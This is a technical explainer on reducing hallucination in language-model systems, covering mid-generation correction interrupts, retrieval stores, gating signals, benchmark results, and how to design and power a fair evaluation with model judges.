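Of every 100 fabrications in the trained model's answers, the monitor caught 56 and missed 44. Of the 56 it caught, the model corrected about 12, properly retracted about 20, and mishandled the other 24. In one failed correction, the model said that two makers of surgical instruments did not exist, though one of them did.

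The score also counts an error whenever a reply changes or withdraws a true claim. Otherwise, a system that retracted everything would score very well. About 15% of the monitor's flags were false alarms. The original model kept the claim in 38% of these cases, but the trained model almost never did, probably because training did not reward keeping a claim.

That policy works when 85% of flags are right. With the more accurate model in the previous section's example, most of the claims challenged would be true. *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that even without such training, models performed worse after someone questioned their answers. A builder should therefore include false alarms in the training examples and reward the model for keeping claims that the records support.

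### Why later text improved

Most of the reduction came from the model making fewer errors in the first place. The trained model produced 15.8 fabrications per answer when the replies stayed outside the answer, and 9.7 when each reply became part of the text it was continuing. The number of checkable claims fell only from about 64 to 59, so the model didn't achieve this just by saying less.

One explanation is that early errors lead to later ones. A model that has invented a court ruling may then invent its date, its judge and its consequences. A correction near the start removes the basis for these details. This would also be consistent with HalluHard, where wrong references reappeared in later answers.

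The results for the original model suggest that this can't be the whole explanation. Its replies properly resolved only about a fifth of the fabrications that the monitor caught, yet inserting them into the answer still cut fabrications from 17.5 to 13.0. The model may have become more careful because its own text now contained several admissions of doubt. The paper similarly suggests that the model learns caution in context from the replies. Inserting the same expressions of doubt at random places would help to separate the two effects.

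The model can also doubt too much. In about 3% of answers, a wrong reply near the beginning disrupted the rest of the answer. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real US Supreme Court decision, the model first corrected a detail of the case, then claimed never to have heard of it, and spent the rest of the answer alternately discussing the case and retracting what it had said. The researchers expect that a stronger model, trained on answers that contain such replies, would avoid this.

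These results come from one 12-billion-parameter model and prompts that asked for many specific facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the training data and graded the final answers, so the system could have learned some of Gemini's mistakes. The researchers checked more than 500 randomly chosen examples by hand. None of the replies drew on retrieved evidence, which probably explains why so few corrections succeeded. A store of records would give the model evidence to use in its corrections.

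### Revising after the draft is complete

The alternative to interrupting is to let the model finish its draft and then revise it. Huang's review describes two well-known methods. RARR searches for evidence on the draft's claims and edits the parts that disagree with it. Chain-of-Verification has the model write questions to test its draft, answer them, and revise the draft.

For order 4471, both methods might generate the question "What delivery time did the supplier give?" RARR would search the supplier's messages and find no answer. In Chain-of-Verification, the model answers from its own knowledge, so it could repeat "between 8 and 10 a.m." Huang identifies this as the method's main limitation. Chain-of-Verification is particularly weak against confident errors, because the model is likely to repeat them in the check.

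RARR has a different limitation. An edit can agree with the evidence and still change what the answer was meant to say. If the draft says that the supplier missed the agreed date, and the evidence shows only what that date was, an editor might rewrite the sentence to state the date and drop the complaint that the supplier missed it.

A finished draft can help the search more than a single sentence because it shows how the claims relate to one another, although Huang warns that it also contains more unsupported assumptions. The reader also gets a text without visible retractions.

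*Features as Rewards* offers an indirect comparison of the two approaches. When the researchers kept the replies outside the answer, the system could resolve errors only after the model had made them, much as revision does. With one reply per flag, this reduced fabrications by 31%, compared with 57% when the replies became part of the text. The comparison is unfair to RARR, whose outside evidence should produce better corrections, but it does show that revision can come too late to stop an early error from leading to others.

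Whether to interrupt during generation or check the finished text depends largely on length. The system can check a one-sentence reply about a delivery date in full before showing it, since there is no later text for an error to affect. In a ten-page report, an early interrupt can prevent later errors that a reviser would have to find and correct one by one.

### Handing over to a person

Some interrupts have no good automatic answer. If two records give different delivery dates and neither replaces the other, another search will probably return the same two records, and the model has no basis for choosing between them.

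Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, describe this kind of handover for CIBC, a Canadian bank. When a model extracting figures from financial documents gives widely varying predictions for a field, the system flags that field for a person to verify. If rewording a question changes the answer, for example from a quarterly profit of $3.7 billion to $4.1 billion, the case goes on to stricter checks.

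Flagging one field takes much less work than sending back the whole document. Likewise, if one date in an answer about order 4471 is disputed, a clerk can check it while the buyer reads the rest. The clerk should see the claim, the relevant records and the searches already made, because with only a warning they would have to start the work again.

Staff time also limits how low the threshold can be. Suppose the system answers 1,000 questions a day and each handover takes six minutes. Handing over 5% of the questions takes five hours of work a day, and handing over 20% takes 20 hours. If most flags are false alarms, the people checking them may start to approve claims without looking.

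## Combining the store and the interrupt in one system

A packaging company gives discounts to its regular customers, and its staff use an assistant with both an episodic store and an error interrupt. The interrupt is a gate whose detector, a second model, compares each claim in a draft answer with the retrieved records. On 7 October a new account manager asks the assistant, "What discount did we agree with Marlow Dairy for 2026?"

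### Following the question through four cases

In the simplest case, the store holds the sales office's email of 14 January: "You will have 12% off every order in 2026." The search finds the email, the sufficiency check accepts it, and the model answers "12%, according to our email of 14 January". The second model finds the figure in the email, so the gate releases the answer. But if the company and Marlow changed the discount to 10% by telephone in June and nobody recorded the call, every component would still confirm the outdated figure.

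Suppose the store has no record for 2026, only an email that gives Marlow 8% for 2025. The sufficiency check should detect the wrong year, and the system then reports that it found no agreement for 2026. If the check misses the year, the model may write "The agreed discount is 8%". The second model finds 8% in the email and may miss the year too. Both checks depend on reading the same email carefully. A date filter in the search would instead catch the error by comparing the year stored in the record with the one in the question.

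The store could also hold two records that disagree. The email says 12%, but an order form that both companies signed on the same day says 10%. If the search returns both, the sufficiency check should flag the contradiction, and the system can show the account manager both figures or ask the sales office. If the search returns only the email, the later checks can't detect the conflict. The answer "12%" is faithful to the email, repeated samples will probably agree on it, and the second model will approve it. The system can prevent this only at the store, by linking the two records when it writes them and retrieving them together.

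In the last case, the right record reaches the model, which writes "12% off every order, provided that Marlow pays within 30 days". The email doesn't mention payment. The store and the sufficiency check have both worked, so only the interrupt can catch the addition. The second model should catch it easily. Agreement between samples is less dependable, because thirty days is a common payment term and the model might add it every time. A smaller addition, such as "12% off list prices", could get past the second model too, because it looks like a paraphrase.

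### A gate with three signals

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification*, by Angelina Hintsanen, tests a gate that needs no access to the model's internals. For each answer it calculates a support deficit:

S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

Each of the three signals lies between 0 and 1.

- A is self-consistency. The system samples three answers and takes the share that agree with the majority.
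- P is paraphrase stability. The system asks the question again in different words and measures how far the wording of the two answers overlaps.
- C is citation coverage, the share of the answer's content words that also appear in the supplied text. It is 0 if there is no text.

The gate blocks any answer with S above 0.55, so the three signals must average at least 0.45 for an answer to get through.

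Hintsanen tested it on 50 hand-made items, ten for each of five situations. In one group, the supplied text answered the question. In the other four, the text was empty or lacked the answer, two sources contradicted each other, the text was on the right topic but lacked the answer, or the prompt required a confident answer to an unanswerable question. Hintsanen ran three OpenAI models on the items under four conditions: with no safeguard, with an instruction to abstain when evidence was insufficient, with the gate, and with both. With both, the system abstained if the model refused or S was too high.

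The table shows the percentage of items on which each system fabricated an answer. One item is 2%.

| Model | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 | 6 | 24 | 4 |

Most of the gate's failures came from contradictory sources. With GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, it released an answer on seven of those ten items. The model had picked one source and stuck with it, so its samples agreed, rewording the question changed little, and many of its words appeared in the text. On the items that got through, A was at least 0.67, P at least 0.46 and C at least 0.26. Even if one answer had all three of these lowest values, its deficit would be

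S = 1 − (0.67 + 0.46 + 0.26) / 3 = 1 − 0.463 = 0.54

This is just under 0.55, so the gate would release the answer. A slightly lower threshold would block this answer, but not one with stronger signals. A better measure of C would not help much either, because the chosen figure does appear in one of the sources. Hintsanen proposes a separate check for contradictions in the supplied text. The Marlow question also needs this check when the email and the order form disagree.

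### Whether the test shows that both are needed

Hintsanen concludes that near-zero hallucination required combining the instruction and the gate. The table doesn't support this for GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o, which reached zero with the instruction alone. For GPT-3.5-turbo, adding the gate reduced fabrications from three items to two. Hintsanen states in advance that it would count against the gate if the combination did no better than the instruction in a larger replication. Two of the three models already show that pattern on a small scale, but fifty items are too few to settle the question, since a system with no fabrications in 50 items could still have a true rate of about 6%.

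The instruction made GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each abstain on one of the ten answerable questions, while the gate never blocked a correct answer to those questions. Combining the two can't prevent these unnecessary abstentions, because the combined system abstains whenever either part does. Hintsanen suggests letting the gate overrule a refusal when S is very low. That could bring back the problem with contradictory sources, since a model that firmly favors one side may also produce a low S.

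A second test provides the best evidence for the gate. It used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, without accompanying text. GPT-3.5-turbo followed the instruction to abstain on only 62 questions, but the gate stopped it from answering any of the 100. An external gate can therefore make a large difference when a model follows instructions poorly.

The test counts every answer as a fabrication, even a true one. This suits a strict episodic system, which must not answer without a record, but it doesn't measure how many false statements the gate prevented. A reply also counted as an abstention only if it began with the word "abstain", so a model that wrote "I don't know" would have failed.

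Blocking answers is also easy when there is no text. C is then zero, so the system allows an answer only if A and P add up to at least 1.35. If two of the three samples agree, P has to reach 0.68, which two free-form answers will rarely do when P is based on shared words. A program that abstained whenever the supplied text was empty would have scored 100% without calling a model, while the combined system makes 22 calls for each question.

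The same test shows roughly how much the results vary by chance. GPT-4o-mini answered none of the 100 questions with the instruction alone and two with the instruction and the gate. Adding a gate can't restore an answer that the instruction has already prevented, so the difference must come from variation between runs. This difference of two percentage points is as large as the improvement from 6% to 4% in the main test.

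All three models are old, and newer ones may be better or worse at following such an instruction. The paper also tested only one wording of the instruction. More importantly for this design, the experiment varied the instruction and the gate but not the store. Every condition received the same text, so the results can't show what an interrupt adds to grounding.

### Why the two benefits don't multiply

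Separate tests of the store and the interrupt can give a wrong estimate of their combined effect, because the interrupt may catch a different share of the errors that remain after grounding. Suppose grounding leaves 12% of drafts with an unsupported claim, and an interrupt catches 70% of unsupported drafts when tested on a model without a store. Multiplying 12% by the 30% that the interrupt misses gives an estimate of 3.6% of drafts getting through with an unsupported claim. But if the interrupt catches only 30% of the drafts that are still wrong after grounding, 8.4% get through.

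This can happen even if the detector gets no worse. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and writes 400 unsupported drafts. Of these, 280 are plain guesses and 120 are errors that look well supported, such as the 8% from the wrong year. The interrupt catches 87% of the guesses and 30% of the other errors.

| | Without the store | With the store |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 280 | 0 |
| Errors that look well supported | 120 | 120 |
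| Unsupported drafts caught | 244 + 36 = 280 | 36 |
| Recall | 70% | 30% |
| Unsupported answers released | 120 | 84 |

Either component alone reduces unsupported answers from 400 to 120. If their benefits multiplied, the two together would leave 36, but they leave 84 because they mostly catch the same errors. In general, the share of unsupported answers released is

P(draft unsupported with the store) × P(interrupt misses it, given that it is unsupported with the store)

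A builder therefore has to measure the interrupt's recall with the store in place.

There is some evidence that detectors lose recall in this way. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, compared several measures of uncertainty, including semantic entropy, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. The results were inconsistent, and most measures became less reliable with the documents present.

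To explain this, Soudani and colleagues set out five rules for how uncertainty should change when a model receives a document. Under one rule, uncertainty should rise when the model repeats an answer that the document contradicts. For example, a model might wrongly name Wembley as Manchester United's stadium both before and after reading a document that names Old Trafford. The existing measures satisfied two of the five rules and broke the other three in most cases. A correction based on the rules improved the measures, so a builder may be able to recover some of the loss. However, the rules assume that the documents are true and don't contradict each other, so they don't cover Marlow's two discounts.

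Some errors are hard for several kinds of detector to catch. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples from errors that varied. The table shows detection AUC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
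| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The model's judgement of its own answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe plus a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from how the errors were chosen, since samples that all agree have no entropy. The lower scores for token probability and the probe are more informative, because they mean that a second detector of the same model's confidence probably won't catch most of the errors the first one missed.

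These errors may also make up a larger share of the total as models improve. Tan and colleagues found that varying errors became much rarer as Qwen2.5 and Llama models increased in size, while repeated errors stayed level or increased slightly. A better model and a store could therefore both remove the errors that an interrupt catches most easily.

Using a different model as the checker helps because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. But Tan and colleagues ran these tests without retrieved text, and two models that read the same record might share more mistakes. For example, both might overlook the year in Marlow's email.

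Adding a store can also raise an interrupt's recall. A checking model needs the email to know whether Marlow's discount depended on payment within 30 days, and with the email it can easily spot the invented condition. The combination may therefore do better or worse than multiplication predicts, depending on the detector and on which errors remain.

### Trials that come close

A direct test would give the same questions to four systems: one with neither component, one with the store, one with the interrupt and one with both. No such trial has been found. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026) describes a tax system that combines compulsory citations with abstention and calls the pair a "layered defense". The system abstains mostly when the retrieved text matches the question poorly. That would help when a record is missing, but probably not with contradictory records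 or the email behind an invented payment condition, because both would match the question well.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) covers three of the four conditions, with a prompt in place of an interrupt. It used 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable because they concerned the future, rested on a false assumption or were too vague. The table gives averages for the six models tested on all three versions of the test.

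| Condition | Answerable questions answered correctly (%) | Unanswerable questions declined (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No search, ordinary prompt | 59.8 | 52.5 |
| Search, ordinary prompt | 71.4 | 50.2 |
| Search, prompt that allows abstention | 69.9 | 60.2 |

The prompt made the models decline ten more of every hundred unanswerable questions, but it lowered their accuracy on answerable ones by 1.5 points. We would need figures for the same prompt without search to tell whether searching made the prompt more or less effective.

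Xie and colleagues report that search reduced average correct abstention from 54.7% to 47.7% across the nine models in their main test. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for much of that drop. The average for the other eight fell from 52.7% to 50.2%.

The content of the search results had a much larger effect. The models declined to answer unanswerable questions only 16–20% of the time when all the retrieved documents seemed to support an answer, but 89–99% of the time when all the documents indicated that the question had no answer. Most collections contain few documents of the second kind, because people rarely write down that something is unknown or never happened. A program can partly make up for this by adding a message when the search finds nothing.

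In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) found that retrieval made models abstain more. They asked 27 models about *Minecraft*, a video game, and included 300 questions about features that the game's wiki documented only after the retrieved pages were saved. Averaged over 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting, correct abstention rose from 17.1% without retrieval to 56.4% with one search. Xie and colleagues' result may differ because their questions were of a different kind. If someone asks about copper horse armour and the retrieved page lists only leather, iron, gold and diamond, the omission is easy to notice. A page about Georgia is less likely to reveal that "What is the capital of Georgia?" might mean the country or the US state.

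Thakur and colleagues also marked the model as failing if it claimed that copper horse armour didn't exist. This is the same mistake as treating an empty search result as proof that the company never agreed a discount.

Letting the models request up to two more searches reduced correct abstention to 46.4% and barely changed accuracy on the answerable questions (68.5% to 69.3%). In one case, a model that had correctly abstained after the first search found a passage about a similar creature in the game and answered from that. An interrupt that responds to doubt by searching again may likewise turn up a related record that makes a wrong answer look supported. The experiment can't separate the effect of the extra text from that of asking the model whether it had enough information.

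Training models to abstain also made them decline answerable questions. With one search, a version of Qwen2.5-3B trained this way correctly declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7%, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) comes closest to a full test of how components combine. The study varied eight stages of a retrieval pipeline over about 450 configurations. Three changes each improved the ranking of retrieved documents, and their separate gains added up to 47%, but the pipeline that combined them improved it by 17%. The changes overlapped because a step that reorders the results already does some of the filtering that another change was meant to provide.

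The best complete pipeline improved faithfulness by 32%, compared with the 28% predicted from the separate gains. Levy and colleagues caution that the match may be a coincidence, because this pipeline didn't contain exactly the components behind the prediction. They also tested every combination of five ways of rewriting the question and four checking options, including no check. Half of the 20 combinations did at least two percentage points better or worse than the separate effects predicted. That experiment used only 43 questions and had no condition without a store, since every pipeline retrieved documents.

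In another of their experiments, adding checks for hallucination and answer quality didn't improve faithfulness. Faithfulness was 0.905 without the checks and 0.894 with both, a difference small enough to be chance. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 9% to 19%, but the sample was small. When the checks found a poor draft, the system refined the retrieved text, and in one case this discarded 14 of the 15 passages, including supporting evidence. An interrupt that searches again should therefore add to the records it already has and drop one only for a stated reason, such as a later record that replaces it.

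## Testing whether the system fabricates less

The test measures what the store and the interrupt each contribute by comparing the model alone, with the store, with the interrupt, and with both. All four versions get the same questions and computing budget. Three more versions serve as controls.

| Version | Store | Interrupt | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | Off | Off | The starting rate of fabrication |
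| Store only | On | Off | The effect of grounding |
| Interrupt only | Off | On | The effect of the interrupt on ungrounded answers |
| Both | On | On | The combined effect |
| Instruction control | On | Off, but the prompt tells the model to abstain if the records don't answer the question | Whether a sentence in the prompt works as well |
| Random control | On | Fires at random, as often as the real one | Whether the detector chooses the right answers to stop |
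| False-record control | On, with some false records added | On | Whether the system repeats a wrong record or catches it |

The most useful comparison is between the store alone and the store with the interrupt, because the store may already have removed the errors that the interrupt catches most easily.

### Running the comparison fairly

Testing only questions about private facts would overstate the store's benefit. Marlow Dairy's discount isn't in the bare model's training data, so the model can only guess or abstain. The test should also include questions about public facts, questions with no matching record, questions whose records lack the answer, and questions whose records conflict. The builder should report results for each kind separately, because the total depends on the mix.

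Switching off the episodic store may also disable the error interrupt if the interrupt's detector compares claims with stored records. One solution is to let the detector read the records while the answering model has no access to them.

The full system might use 12,000 tokens on a question that the bare model answers with 1,000, and the extra computation could explain part of the full system's advantage. To match the budget, the bare model can answer each question twelve times, and a program can choose the most common answer. Huang asks that comparisons between retrieval methods use the same document collection, count searches and model calls, and score finding the evidence separately from answering the question. A single score would not show whether a system improved by finding a missing record or by making better use of one it had already found.

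The instruction control takes little effort to run and may be hard to outperform. In Hintsanen's 50-item test, an instruction alone eliminated every fabrication in two of the three models.

The random control is necessary because blocking any answers will remove some fabrications. Suppose the model writes 1,000 drafts, of which 800 are right and 200 contain fabrications. An interrupt that blocks 300 at random leaves about 560 right answers and 140 fabricated ones, a 30% fall in fabrications. A real interrupt that blocks 150 of each leaves 650 right answers and 50 fabricated ones, so the detector's contribution is the further reduction of 90 fabrications. If the interrupt rewrites answers instead of blocking them, a control that rewrites randomly chosen answers measures how much of the improvement comes from rewriting alone.

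For the false-record control, the builder copies the store and changes the facts in, say, 50 records, for example by changing Marlow's discount from 12% to 21%. Huang recommends testing with correct passages, misleading passages and passages that omit the answer, which separates how sensitive a model is to evidence from how reliable it is when the evidence is wrong.

### What to report

A test should report fabrications both per claim and per answer. Suppose 100 answers contain ten claims each, and 50 of the 1,000 claims are fabricated. The rate per claim is 5%, but the share of answers containing a fabrication could be anywhere from 5%, if the fabrications are concentrated in five answers, to 50%, if each is in a different answer. The number of supported claims per answer also matters, because a system can lower its rate per claim by adding safe statements.

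For some uses, one fabrication is enough to fail the whole answer. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, describes a legal benchmark that gives no credit for work containing a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

Shorter answers aren't necessarily more accurate. In October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter replies. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the average length of its answers to a set of health questions fell by about 12%, but the new version had higher factual error rates than the previous one on all six of OpenAI's measures.

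Faithfulness and factual correctness need separate scores because they can move in opposite directions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a test of 4,326 Google searches by Oumi, an AI company. Between October and February, after Google changed the underlying model, the share of answers that were correct rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of those correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. By these figures, answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% of the total to 40%, which left readers less able to check answers against the linked pages.

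Average delay can hide long waits. If 90 answers take two seconds each and ten take 20 seconds because they trigger a new search, the average is 3.8 seconds, but one user in ten waits 20. The interrupt's cost should include its checking model and any staff time. If the interrupt adds one cent per question and prevents two fabrications in every 100 questions, preventing each one costs 50 cents.

### Lowering the rate by answering less

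A system can greatly reduce its fabrication rate without getting better at answering any question. Suppose a test has 500 easy questions, on which the model is wrong 4% of the time, and 500 hard ones, on which it is wrong 40% of the time. An interrupt then blocks every hard question.

| | Answers everything | Answers only the easy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 780 | 480 |
| Wrong answers | 220 | 20 |
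| Abstentions | 0 | 500 |
| Coverage | 100% | 50% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 22% | 2% |
| Wrong, out of answers given | 22% | 4% |

The system now gives 91% fewer wrong answers, but also 300 fewer right ones. On the questions that both versions answered, each has an error rate of 4%, so accuracy on those questions has not improved. Blocking the hard questions may still be worthwhile. Under the scoring rule used earlier to set thresholds, it improves the score when c, the penalty for a wrong answer, is above 1.5.

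Two interrupts are easier to compare at the same coverage. If both release answers to 80% of the questions and one releases half as many wrong answers, that one is better at choosing which answers to release. The builder should fix the thresholds before the test, using separate questions.

### How often current models fabricate

How much fabrication the two components can prevent depends on how often the model fabricates without them. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual recall and of whether models recognize the limits of their knowledge. The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics. A grading model marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

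The test's "hallucination rate" is

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't answer correctly. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reports a rate of 91% for Gemini 3 Flash on the original version of the test. If the model had answered half the questions correctly, it would have been wrong on about 46% of all the questions, not 91%.

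In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, attributes the 4.2% rate to Carbon, probably by confusing it with Argon. OpenAI also reported 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, but on a different test, so the match is a coincidence.

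Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score on the test, 54, but that score rewards right answers as well as penalizing wrong ones. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) instead calls Carbon "the least likely to hallucinate". If each right answer adds a point and each wrong one subtracts a point, the published figures can be used to estimate how often a model was wrong. The table compares Carbon with Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model on the test. The net scores, Carbon's hallucination rate and Fable's share of right answers are published, and the other values are estimates from rounded figures.

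| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Right, out of all questions | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 5% | 22% |
| Partly right or not attempted | 37% | 10% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 11% | 69% |
| Wrong, out of answers marked right or wrong | 7% | 24% |

Fable answered more questions correctly than Carbon but rarely abstained. It would score higher than Carbon if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about 0.54 points. Argon probably abstained more often than either. Its hallucination rate was 4% and its net score isn't among the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

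These models do better than those of a year earlier. When the test first appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models gave right answers only slightly more often than wrong ones. The size of the improvement is uncertain because version 1.1 has different questions. The figures also don't cover Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4 Neon, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists as released between 9 and 18 November.

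A company's own tests may not measure how often a model fabricates overall. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers cases that users flagged. People are more likely to flag answers that look wrong, so a rate on those cases wouldn't show how often the model fabricates in ordinary use. The card classes a separate test with a broken search tool under deception, so the hallucination figures could leave out invented search results.

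The following rates all relate to fabrication, but they have different denominators.

| Test | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | Wrong answers | Questions not answered correctly |
| SimpleQA, as OpenAI reports it | Wrong answers | All questions |
| HalluHard, subjects with citations | Claims whose source doesn't exist or doesn't support them | Cited claims in the sample |
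| Oumi's check of Google's sources | Correct answers that the linked pages don't fully support | Correct answers |

Two tests wouldn't be comparable, even with matching denominators, if their questions or judges differed. Sims, in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day*, reports Google's internal finding that Gemini 3 hallucinates 28% of the time without search. Oumi found that about 9% of Gemini 3's answers with search were wrong. The two companies ran separate tests, so the difference may not be due to search.

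These figures can't replace testing an episodic system's bare model on the builder's own questions. AA-Omniscience tests a model's recall, but the assistant's errors may come from misreading an email or trusting an outdated record.

### How many questions the test needs

To tell whether a fall from 6% to 4%, like GPT-3.5-turbo's in Hintsanen's test, is real, a test with separate questions for each version needs

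n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

questions per version. Here p₁ and p₂ are the two fabrication rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real one (its power). With rates of 6% and 4%,

n = 7.84 × (0.0564 + 0.0384) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,860

So each version needs roughly 1,900 independent questions, compared with the 50 in Hintsanen's test.

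The lower a model's error rate, the more questions a test needs to detect the same relative improvement. Detecting a one-third drop would take about 430 questions per version for Fable, whose error rate is 22%, and about 2,500 for Carbon, whose rate is just under 5%.

Giving both versions the same questions can reduce these numbers. Some questions are easy for both versions and others defeat both, so only the questions on which the results differ help to separate them. If d is the share of such questions and δ is the difference between the two fabrication rates, the approximate number needed is

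n = 7.84 × (d − δ²) / δ²

Suppose the interrupt prevents a fabrication on 3% of questions and causes one on another 1%. Then d is 4%, δ is 2%, and the test needs about 780 questions. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, d would be about 9.5%, and the test would again need about 1,860 questions. A paired design therefore helps only to the extent that the two versions tend to succeed and fail on the same questions.

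The test needs the fewest questions when the gate can only release or block an answer. The builder can save the drafts from the store-only version and run the gate on those same drafts. Because the gate can't add a fabrication, a fall from 6% to 4% gives a d of 2%, and about 400 questions are enough. Using saved drafts also removes the random variation between two runs of the model.

Claims from the same answer are not independent, because one misunderstanding can produce several fabrications. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

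1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of claims per answer and ρ measures how closely errors in the same answer go together. With ten claims per answer and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 2.8. The 1,860 independent claims become about 5,200, or 520 answers. Running the same question several times doesn't create new independent questions either, although it does show how much the system's answers vary.

### When the judge makes mistakes

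People can't easily check thousands of answers, so most tests use a model as the judge. Suppose the judge catches 80% of fabricated answers, a recall similar to Claude's on planted errors in the tests by Obeso and colleagues. It also wrongly flags 5% of supported answers. With a true fabrication rate of 6%, it reports

0.80 × 6% + 0.05 × 94% = 9.5%

With a true rate of 4%, the measured rate is 8.0%. A true fall of one-third therefore looks like a fall of about one-sixth. Detecting this smaller difference with separate questions would take about 5,600 questions per version instead of 1,860.

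If s is the judge's recall and f is its false-alarm rate, the builder can recover the true rate from the reported rate q:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

For the first system, this gives (9.5% − 5%) / 75% = 6%. To estimate s and f, people have to label a sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts or knowing which version wrote each answer. When fabrications are rare, small errors in f change the estimated fabrication rate substantially. If the true false-alarm rate were 4% instead of 5%, the same reported rate would mean a fabrication rate of 7.2%. Estimating f to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 answers that people have labeled as supported.

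Another method avoids estimating s and f separately. The judge marks every answer, and people mark a random sample. Suppose the judge flags 9.5% of all answers. In the sample, it flags 10% and people flag 6.5%. Subtracting this 3.5-point difference from 9.5% gives a corrected rate of 6%. The sample must be random because people who check only the flagged answers won't find the fabrications that the judge missed.

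The builder should make these corrections separately for each version, because answers from the store contain quotations and record numbers, which may make a judge more lenient. If two versions each fabricate 6% of the time, but the judge's false-alarm rate is 5% for one and 3% for the other, the measured rates will be 9.5% and 7.6%, a difference due entirely to the judge.

The judge should also be a different model from the interrupt's detector. If the same model does both jobs, it may overlook the same fabrication twice, and the test will count the answer as clean. Artificial Analysis uses judges from three companies in its test of office work, to reduce bias towards models from the same family. It uses the same judge for a given rubric check on every model, which keeps comparisons consistent.

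The judge's instructions and materials matter as much as the choice of model. In the same test, Artificial Analysis tells the judge to assess whether citations are "present, specific, and well-formed" but doesn't give it access to the cited sources, so a well-formatted invented citation could pass. The judge needs the retrieved records to measure faithfulness, and a reference answer that someone has checked independently of the store to measure factual correctness.

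Changing the judge halfway through a test can also produce a false improvement. When Artificial Analysis (2026) moved several of its benchmarks to a newer grading model, most models' overall scores changed by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7 points. If a builder has to replace the judge, the new one should regrade all the saved answers, including those from earlier versions of the system.
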